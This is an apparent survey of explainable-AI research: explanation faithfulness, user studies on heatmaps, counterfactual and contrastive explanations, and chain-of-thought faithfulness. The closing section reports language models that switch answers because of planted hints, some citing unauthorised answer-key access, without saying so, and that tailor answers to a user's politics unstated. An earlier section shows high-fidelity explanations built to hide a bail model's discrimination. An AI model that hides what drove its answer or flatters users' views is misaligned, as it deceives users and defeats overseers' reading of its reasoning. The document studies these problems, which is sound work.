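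Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few of the links between words and labels without learning how all the words combine. This may be enough to change a review's label by editing a few influential words, but not to predict the label, which requires weighing the whole review.

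## Must an explanation be correct to help?

The word lists helped people change BERT's labels even though they only approximated what BERT was doing. Most explanations of complex systems are also approximations, and the people who receive them usually can't check how accurate they are.

### Correct and convincing

Correctness, also called faithfulness or fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what drove the system's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. An explanation can have one without the other. Blaming a refusal on the size of the loan was plausible but incorrect, because the lender's formula ignores the loan amount. LIME's finding that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" was correct, but few people would consider that word a sensible sign of atheism.

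Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people how convincing an explanation is, or by comparing it with the explanations people would have given. Correctness is harder to measure because nobody can directly look up the reasons for a complex model's decision. Baer and colleagues describe two common ways to measure it.

One way to test an explanation is to change the inputs in the order of importance it gives them and see how much the output changes. The refused loan applicant's attribution ranked her missed payments first. Replacing her two missed payments with the average, which is one, raises her score from 7 to 10, enough for a loan. An explanation that ranked her time in the job first would do worse on this test, because replacing her three years with the average, which is four, raises her score only to 8. But the result depends on what the tester puts in place of the original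 input. Setting her income to zero changes her score by 10 points, while setting her missed payments to zero changes it by only 6, so an explanation that ranked income first would do best if the tester used zeros.

The other approach uses artificial data in which only one known part of each input determines the right answer. Researchers train a system on it and measure how much the explanation's highlights overlap with that part. This assumes that an accurate system uses the part they intended, which may be false. The two approaches can also produce different results for the same explanation.

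### Moving the highlight

Baer and colleagues avoided these problems in their experiment with line charts by simulating the AI as well as the data. They knew which stretch of each line determined its label because they had written the rule. Of their 200 participants, 51 saw heatmaps in the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted the heatmap left or right so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. The heatmaps looked equally convincing in all four groups. The rest of each line rose and fell at random, with peaks and dips of similar size, so people couldn't easily find the stretch that mattered without help.

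| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Average accuracy at predicting the AI | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. The 6.6-point drop between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the true difference could plausibly range from a drop of about 15 points to a small gain. Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

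They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. But the results fit a steady decline to chance about as well, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and people who saw the 70% correct heatmaps were already close to that.

Twenty-three people with fully correct heatmaps got at least 16 of the 20 test charts right, but nobody with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct did. Poorer heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

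Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people named the right rule, and 12 of them were among the 23 who predicted well. In the 85% group, 17 people named the rule, but only eight of them predicted well. The researchers counted even a brief mention of peaks as correct, so some of these people may have only partly understood the rule.

Participants' own ratings were a poor way to detect incorrect explanations. In the fully correct group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% still agreed, although they predicted little better than chance. People with fully correct heatmaps who gave higher ratings also tended to predict somewhat better (the correlations for five statements ranged from 0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most of these correlations were close to zero.

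### The truth and the whole truth

Under Kulesza and colleagues' distinction, an explanation is sound if what it includes is true of the system, and complete if it covers everything the system does. If the lender left out the points for time in the job, its explanation would be sound but incomplete. An applicant's colleague with an income of $40,000, no missed payments and three years in the job would then expect a score of 8 and a refusal, but he would score 11. The lender could also mention all three inputs but wrongly say that each year in the job adds 2 points. The refused applicant would then calculate 10 − 6 + 6 = 10 and think she should have got the loan.

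In a small study of a music recommender, Kulesza and colleagues found that completeness helped people's mental models more than soundness did. But when soundness was very low, people found the explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. This is a reason to avoid oversimplifying explanations, even for people who have little time.

Baer and colleagues' shifted heatmaps were less sound, because they highlighted part of the wrong stretch, and less complete, because they missed part of the right one. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether people failed because the heatmaps gave too little information or because they drew attention to the wrong place.

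### Reasons with nothing in them

An explanation can also affect people when it contains almost no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher approached people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to everyone at a copying machine, 93% agreed.

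Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with an app that appeared to recommend meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Eight of the ten people with empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of those with real explanations and two of those with none. The people with empty explanations also expressed more trust in the app than those with none.

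The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. However, one of the "empty" explanations was that following the recommendation would give the best result, which is a claim about the recommendation's quality. All four people who chose the salad in the group that received it said they had wanted the best result for the mother. The groups were also too small for statistical tests.

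Empty or false explanations don't always make people trust or follow an AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. By contrast, *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) tested 162 people on a task they could hardly judge for themselves, and potentially misleading explanations significantly increased their trust in an unreliable system. The Eurovision participants may have been less swayed because they had their own opinions about the right answer, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

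### How an explanation can match every decision and still mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that a common way of measuring fidelity can miss a serious problem. They considered explanations that consist of a readable set of rules standing in for a complex model. For such an explanation,

Fidelity = 1 − the share of cases in which the rules and the model give different outputs

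Suppose a lender refuses every member of one ethnic group and nobody else, and the whole group lives in one postcode where nobody else lives. The rule "refuse everyone in that postcode" matches all of the lender's decisions, so its fidelity is 100%, but it gives the wrong reason and hides the discrimination. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen when two inputs are perfectly correlated and the explanation mentions the one the model doesn't use. They also show that similarly misleading explanations can exist without perfect correlation, if other inputs are good enough to reconstruct the hidden one.

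To test the effect on people, researchers asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use in bail decisions. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. They wrote three explanations of the model, and each matched at least 97% of its decisions.

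Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentioned race and gender? | Mentioned jail and court record? | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
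| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, so these percentages are rough, but the differences are very large. The students had also read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes. The researchers had built the most trusted explanation from the students' own wishes, which made it highly plausible. A company that wanted to hide discrimination could build its explanations the same way.

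### Wrong reasons for right answers

A false explanation can also lead people to reject good advice. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 136 people identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI that was right about half of them. The AI explained its answers with either a sentence or three similar photographs, and some of the explanations were wrong. Among the 53 non-experts, those who read sentences identified 49% of the birds when the explanation was correct and 37% when it was wrong, while those who saw photographs identified 49% and 43%. Experts' willingness to accept the AI's correct answers depended less on whether the explanation was correct, presumably because they knew more about birds.

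But correct explanations could also make the AI's mistakes more persuasive. When experts had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs were incorrect, but only 29% if the photographs were correct. Correct sentences did not have this effect.

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether the harm lasts after people stop using the AI. They asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. A language model, GPT-4o, supplied the answers and explanations, and the researchers made sure every answer was right. Participants did one round with or without this help, then another with no help.

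| Help in the first round | Correct in the first round | Correct later, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% |
| Answers only | 88% | 65% |
| Answers with correct explanations | 93% | 73% |
| Answers with incorrect explanations | 86% | 63% |

In the first round, people did significantly worse with incorrect explanations than with correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues also describe lasting harm to people's skills, but the later difference between 73% and 63% was not statistically significant in their planned test. People who had seen incorrect explanations also did about as well later as those who had seen only answers. People's written descriptions of the three styles afterwards gave some evidence of harm. Those who had seen incorrect explanations scored significantly lower on these than those who had seen only answers (55% against 62%), but not significantly lower than those who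 had seen correct explanations.

The researchers counted an explanation as incorrect if it did not fit the AI's answer and misdescribed the building's style. They did not check what had actually led GPT-4o to its answer. The "correct" explanations therefore justified the answer well, but they may or may not have described how the model reached it. A false claim about the AI might also do different harm from a false claim about buildings.

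False claims about the world can be persuasive. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones. People found logically invalid explanations less credible, so they could notice some kinds of flaw.

### Does understanding require truth?

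If false explanations can mislead people this badly, it may seem that only true ones can give real understanding. Philosophers disagree about this, and their disagreement bears on whether anyone should use black-box models for important decisions. The argument against such models can run as follows:

1. An explanation must be true. Otherwise, the old theory that the Sun and planets circle the Earth would count as a genuine explanation of how they move across the sky.
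2. People can understand something only through an explanation of it.
3. Any explanation simpler than a black-box model must differ from it somewhere, so it is partly false.
4. People therefore cannot understand a black-box model through a simpler explanation.
5. When a decision has serious consequences, people need to understand the model that makes it.
6. Such decisions therefore require models that people can read directly.

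According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reached a similar conclusion in 2019, arguing that people should stop using black-box models in high-stakes cases because explanations of them "must be wrong". Rudin's recommendation doesn't depend on the first two premises, since a partly false explanation could be too dangerous to use even if it gave some understanding. Her recommendation is easier to accept if readable models are nearly as accurate as black boxes. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, report that some researchers think black boxes improve only slightly on older methods. They add that decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, remain popular in finance, where most data come in tables.

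Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accepts that explanations must be true and that nobody can give a fully true explanation of a single decision by a deep neural network. But he argues that people can also gain understanding from analogies, examples, simulations and simplified models, some of which are literally false. Philosophers called moderate factivists allow this as long as the central claims are true. Catherine Elgin goes further and calls the useful idealisations of science "felicitous falsehoods".

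An idealisation is a deliberate distortion, such as ignoring friction in a physics problem. Sullivan points out that idealisations are common in science and that scientists have not traditionally required their models to be strictly true. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that an explanation of an AI model can likewise give adequate understanding without matching the model perfectly or working in a similar way. Fleisher is replying to the objection that explanations produced after a decision are mere rationalisations.

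Suppose again that the lender refuses anyone with three or more missed payments, whatever their score. The points formula is then false as a general description, but it still works for everyone with fewer missed payments, so the refused applicant could use it to find out how to get a loan. It would mislead someone with an income of $100,000, three missed payments and three years in the job, because it gives them a score of 20 − 9 + 3 = 14, but the lender would still refuse them.

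The comparison with science works best when people know where an approximation fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Newton's physics, which engineers know is good enough for most everyday work but not for GPS satellites, whose designers must allow for relativity. They argue that XAI researchers generally don't establish where their approximations fail, let alone tell users.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on what someone wants to know. The bail explanation that left out race and gender predicted almost all of the model's decisions. For a clerk who only wanted to predict them, it might have been a useful simplification. But it was badly misleading for law students deciding whether to deploy the model, because the model's use of race and gender was their main objection. Even a moderate factivist would have to say which claims are central, and those would differ for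 the clerk and the students.

### Can experiments settle the dispute?

In Baer and colleagues' study, eight people with 85% correct heatmaps named the right rule and predicted the AI well. This is weak evidence against the view that understanding requires a fully true explanation, because these people also learned the AI's answer after every practice chart, and there was no group without heatmaps. Some of them might have worked out the rule without help from the heatmaps, or in spite of them. The errors were also unlike idealisations. The researchers shifted the heatmaps in a random direction, whereas a scientist might ignore friction because it matters little for the problem. A fairer test would compare a full explanation with a deliberate simplification, and tell some participants where the simplification fails.

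Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means, which no experiment can settle. The nine people with fully correct heatmaps who predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern had some understanding if it means the ability to predict, but may have had none if it requires true beliefs about the rule.

Experiments can test whether people understand the readable models that Rudin recommends. Encouragingly, almost all the law students rejected the bail model once they could see from its actual rules that it used race and gender. But a model that is readable in principle can still be hard to understand. Páez notes that long lists of rules and deep decision trees can be opaque. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing the weights helped people predict a model's output when it had two inputs, but not when it had eight.

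## Do contrastive, selective and interactive explanations work better?

If eight weights are too many for people to use, an explanation could leave most of them out. Miller's account of everyday explanation suggests addressing the contrast the person has in mind, mentioning only one or two causes, and letting the person ask for more. Experiments can test each of these ideas on AI systems, but their effects are hard to separate because an explanation that addresses a contrast is usually also shorter.

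### How to compute a counterfactual explanation

Researchers often cite Miller's work on contrast as a reason to use counterfactual explanations. To find one, a computer searches for a small change to the input that gives the desired output. Wachter and colleagues express the search as follows:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is a changed input, f(x′) is the model's output for it, and y′ is the desired output. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the input has changed, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching y′. The computer finds the best x′ for a low λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′.

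As a first choice of distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the inputs. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale.

Suppose the median absolute deviation of applicants' incomes is $20,000. The refused loan applicant scored 7 and needed 10, so y′ is 10. The table shows what the search would calculate for three possible incomes.

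| Income | Score | Distance | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (unchanged) | 7 | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |
| $60,000 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| $65,000 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When λ is 0.1, $60,000 has the lowest total but is not enough for a loan. When λ is 1, $65,000 has the lowest total and is enough.

The search also has to compare different kinds of change, so the explanation an applicant receives depends partly on how much other applicants' incomes vary. If the median absolute deviation is one for missed payments and two for years in the job, one fewer missed payment has a distance of 1, and three more years in the job have a distance of 1.5. The closest counterfactual is the $15,000 increase in income, at 0.75. But if applicants' incomes varied half as much, the same $15,000 would have a distance of 1.5, and the closest counterfactual would be one fewer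 missed payment.

A poor distance measure can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. When they measured distance by simply adding up the squared differences, the search returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student. Grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grades added little to the distance.

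### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, while a contrastive explanation describes the difference between two outcomes. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) point out that the two are hard to tell apart when a system has only two possible outputs. For example, when a lender refuses an applicant who expected approval, approval is also the only other decision the lender could have made.

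The difference between counterfactual and contrastive explanations matters when there are more outputs. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) returns to the imaginary program that labels arthropods, and adds that it answers "unknown" for any animal that doesn't fit its table. Suppose it labels a picture as a bee, but the user thought the animal was a fly. A correct counterfactual explanation would be that without a stinger, the animal would have been labelled "unknown", because changing one feature is enough to change the label. But this doesn't explain why the program didn't choose "fly". A contrastive explanation would be that the animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings.

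Miller's formal definition pairs each relevant feature of the bee with the value it would need for the label "fly", and leaves out features the two share, such as having six legs. Miller proves that switching all the paired values would produce the other label. The search that Wachter and colleagues describe could find the same change if someone set the desired output to "fly", but they would have to know that the user had a fly in mind. According to Buçinca and colleagues, many existing methods use whichever alternative is closest in the model, which a person might not consider.

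### Does a contrast help?

People ask machines contrastive questions. Miller cites user studies in which "Why not?" questions were important to people using applications that respond to their surroundings, and users of a virtual pilot asked about alternatives. If Miller's account is right, people should also learn more from answers to such questions than from other explanations.

However, *Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) cites an early study by Lim and colleagues in which rules helped people understand a system's behaviour, especially when they explained why the system did something rather than why it didn't do something else.

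Van der Waa and colleagues compared two kinds of contrastive explanation. They asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had it, and showed them a system's advice to take more or less insulin than usual in 18 situations. Some participants saw rules, which gave the value of a factor, such as temperature, at which the advice would have changed. Others saw examples, which described one similar situation where the same advice had proved correct and another where different advice had proved correct. A third group saw no explanations.

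In 30 new situations, people who had seen rules were better than the other groups at naming the factor that decided the system's advice, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the advice. People who had seen rules also felt they understood the system better than those without explanations. Across all participants, however, ratings of understanding had almost no correlation (−0.007) with how well people predicted the advice.

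In a second experiment, another 45 people made their own decisions about the dose with advice from a system that was right two-thirds of the time. Both rules and examples made them follow the advice more often, but neither helped them make more correct decisions. With about 15 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They also can't show what the contrast contributed, because both kinds of explanation were contrastive.

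Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones in *Features of Explainability* (2022). According to Celar and Byrne's *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (2023), people were more satisfied with a system that gave counterfactual explanations and trusted it more, but both kinds of explanation helped them equally to predict its decisions.

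Celar and Byrne's own experiments used an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. For example, participants read either that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units of alcohol, or that she was under the limit because she had drunk few units. Other participants saw the same cases presented as decisions about whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe to handle. Everyone studied 16 cases with explanations and then judged 16 new cases without explanations.

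In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful but did not predict better with them. Average accuracy was 66% for the alcohol cases and 56% for the chemical cases, so familiarity with the subject mattered more than the wording of the explanation.

In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that each case was about themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactual explanations made the correct decision slightly more often. Celar and Byrne think this may be because people often use counterfactual thoughts to plan their own behaviour.

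However, people who had read counterfactuals were about 15 percentage points more accurate when it was safe to go ahead, but about 8 points less accurate when it was not. They were more willing to go ahead in both cases. Someone who wants to prevent drunk driving might well prefer the causal explanations, even though they led to fewer correct decisions overall.

A counterfactual explanation usually gives one exact value that would have changed the output, such as an income of $65,000, but it can also give a range of such values. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared counterfactuals with exact values, counterfactuals with ranges, SHAP values and no explanation in an experiment with 236 people. Participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with the help of an AI that used ten facts about each house. The counterfactual explanations described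 changes that would have lowered the AI's price by €50,000.

While the AI's prices and explanations were visible, people who saw ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than people without explanations, but people who saw exact values or SHAP values did not. Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are the best of the three for understanding, but the three did not differ significantly from one another.

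These estimates are also a doubtful measure of how well people understood the AI. People made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI, so someone could improve their estimates by staying closer to its price. When Röber and colleagues later asked participants to predict the AI's price for 20 new houses, no kind of explanation made a significant difference. In a final task, people who had seen ranges more often chose to let the AI estimate the price than people who had seen no explanations. This fits the idea that ranges made people follow the AI more, whether or not they understood it better.

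### Guessing what the person would have said

None of these explanations were tailored to what a particular person expected. Buçinca and colleagues came closer by predicting people's likely answer and explaining why the AI's answer differed.

The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle, become more flexible and exercise indoors with other people. The AI recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation describes its intensity, its benefits and how well it suits her preferences. According to the contrastive explanation, many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

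To choose the alternative, the researchers trained a simple model on choices lay people had made without help. They compared this alternative with one picked at random and with the participant's own first answer. Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with help (except for one group, which got no help), then another five alone. The table gives their accuracy on the last five, adjusted for their accuracy on the first five.

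| Help on the 14 middle tasks | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI's choice with a one-sided explanation | 39% |
| AI's choice contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
| AI's choice contrasted with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| AI's choice contrasted with a likely human answer | 47% |

In one experiment, people learned significantly more from explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with a likely human answer than from one-sided explanations. This is the best evidence so far that contrast can make an AI's explanations more useful, but the experiment measured how well people learned to choose exercises, not how well they understood the AI.

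The evidence that the alternative must match what the person thinks is weaker. The difference between likely and random alternatives was only marginally significant. Contrasts with people's own answers did not teach them significantly more than one-sided explanations did, although Miller's account might lead one to expect these contrasts to work best, since nobody had to guess what people were thinking. Timing may have mattered, because these participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's choice. They also felt less competent than people who saw either of the other contrasts.

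Contrasts did not help people notice the AI's mistakes. The researchers made the AI recommend the wrong exercise in four of the 14 tasks. Participants followed 58% of these recommendations, whether they saw one-sided explanations or contrasts with a likely human answer. When the AI was wrong, people across all the groups with an AI chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who did the same tasks without an AI.

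This may be partly because of how the researchers designed the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise that lay people were most likely to choose, and the explanation contrasted this with another wrong answer. The contrast could therefore hardly correct people's misconceptions.

### Does it help to leave causes out?

Miller's account predicts that people will get more from one or two well-chosen causes than from a complete list. The exercise experiment offers only indirect evidence, because its contrastive explanations were also shorter. They covered only the differences between two exercises, so people may have learned more simply because they had less to read. But contrasts with a random alternative also left out what the exercises had in common, and people learned about as much from these as from the one-sided explanations, so leaving things out was probably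 not enough on its own to help people learn more.

An explanation can also be too short. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a study in which people relied too much on a system when its rules mentioned too many factors and too much on their own judgment when the rules mentioned too few.

Another way to select causes is to start from the ones a person already considers important. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with people deciding whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first named the three facts that had most influenced their own decision. For one group, a chatbot then guided the conversation towards those facts and pointed out how the AI had used them. This group did not trust the AI significantly more, or judge any better when to rely on it, than people who used the same chatbot without this guidance. The chatbot still offered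 all its other explanations, so the experiment tested directing people's attention to some causes, not leaving the others out.

Shorter explanations also carry a risk, as the law school example shows. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. With their preferred measure of distance, the search changed as few inputs as possible. For the three white students, the answer was a different entrance exam score, but for the two Black students it was a different score and being white.

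The same network made all five predictions, but the white students' explanations don't show that it used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected characteristic unchanged is not evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant. None of the five explanations mentions the students' earlier grades, although the network used those too.

In this case, nobody was trying to hide anything. The search tends to change few inputs, which also makes its explanations easy to read.

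### Does conversation help?

If explaining is a kind of conversation, people should understand a system better when they can ask it questions. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 306 people. Each participant judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, through a dashboard with a tab for each kind, a chatbot with preset questions, a version of that chatbot that guided them towards their own three facts, or a GPT-4 chatbot that let them ask questions in their own words.

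| Help with the AI's advice | Average time | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 minutes | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with preset questions | 52 minutes | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot guided by the person's own facts | 45 minutes | 52% | 26% | 64% |
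| GPT-4 chatbot | 62 minutes | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Participants who used the dashboard or either of the simpler chatbots rated the AI as easier to understand and predict than those who had only its advice. But all four groups with explanations were much more likely than those with advice alone to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. People who felt they understood the AI better also tended to rely on it too much. Only the chatbot with preset questions made people significantly more likely to accept good advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they made correct decisions.

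In the study by He and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two simpler chatbots. The tests therefore don't support the paper's summary, which says that the chatbot gave people a better understanding than the dashboard did.

The researchers also compared the three facts each person said had influenced their decision with SHAP's ranking of what had influenced the AI. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot matched the ranking significantly less well than those who used the dashboard or the simpler chatbots. This is an imperfect measure of understanding, because someone could know what the AI relied on and choose to rely on something else. But there is no sign here that freer conversation helped, even though the GPT-4 group spent the most time on the study. That group also gave up their correct answers most often.

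An earlier study by Slack and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, had more encouraging results. Most participants preferred a system called TalkToModel to a dashboard, and it helped them perform better. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. Neither fully tests Miller's idea that a good explainer keeps track of what the listener already knows. The simpler chatbots let people choose from a menu of questions, which is much more limited than an ordinary conversation.

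### How well do Miller's claims hold up?

| Claim | Support from studies of AI systems | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| People ask why a system did one thing and not another. | Direct | How often the system can guess the alternative they have in mind |
| Contrastive explanations help more than other kinds. | Mixed: they improved people's own skill at a task, but not their predictions of an AI | Whether the alternative has to match what the person was thinking |
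| A few well-chosen causes help more than a full list. | Weak and indirect | Whether people benefit from the causes they would normally select, such as abnormal events and deliberate acts |
| Causes persuade people more than probabilities do. | None of these experiments tested it | Whether this holds for a system whose decisions depend on statistical patterns |
| Explanations work better as a conversation. | Mixed: people may prefer it, but it can increase overreliance | Whether a system that keeps track of what the person knows would do better |

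Miller's claims seem to be a better guide to what people like than to what helps them. People rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful even though they predicted an AI no better with them, and most preferred TalkToModel to a dashboard. This may be because his evidence came mainly from studies of how people explain things to one another.

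## Do a language model's accounts of itself help people predict it?

The GPT-4 chatbot that He and colleagues tested answered questions about a separate credit model. People can also ask a language model why it gave a particular answer, in which case the same system produces both the decision and the explanation.

A language model can explain itself before it answers, by writing out a series of steps (chain-of-thought reasoning), or afterwards, by giving reasons for its answer (a post-hoc rationale). It generates both kinds of explanation as it does any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Nothing in this process checks the explanation against the calculations that produced the answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that language models learn to imitate how people explain human decisions. A model may therefore give a sensible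 human reason for an answer it reached in some other way.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses the applicant and writes that her missed payments outweighed her income. With the formula, anyone could check such an account by adding up the points, but the language model has no points to add up.

Something in a question can push a model towards an answer, and the model can then write chain-of-thought steps that lead there. These steps may still seem more trustworthy than a post-hoc rationale, because the model writes them before it answers. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning treated it as a way to interpret models.

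### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its own answer by adding a hint to the question that could sway the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions the hint. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gives the wording of one of their hints, in which the user adds "I think the answer is" and names an option. Another hint was a pattern in the position of the right answers to some example questions. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that such hints changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

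Some of these hints no longer work on leading models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini medical questions after three examples in which the right answer was always B. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, but the pattern had hardly affected their answers.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download:

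1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Young keeps the case only if the model has switched to the hinted option.
4. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint.

The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not reliably higher for larger models. It also depended on which hint the model was given.

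| What the hint stated | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates don't prove that reasoning has become more complete since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier score, but Young thinks the difference comes from the more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three ways of judging the reasoning to the same 10,276 cases and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

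Someone who reads only the final answer will learn much less about the hints. Young searched for telltale words such as "professor" and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

In a hint test, a chance change in the answer can also be mistaken for an effect of the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Young reduced this problem by using settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

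Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, applied a stricter standard to newer models. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, questions whose answers might be swayed by a user's preferences. For example, one question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model received evidence that the user was liberal or conservative. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as when a model looks something up.

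Gema and colleagues counted the reasoning as complete only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Mentioning the user's politics was not enough. They calculated how often a model tailored its answer without stating this decision:

Unstated tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without stating the decision in the reasoning.

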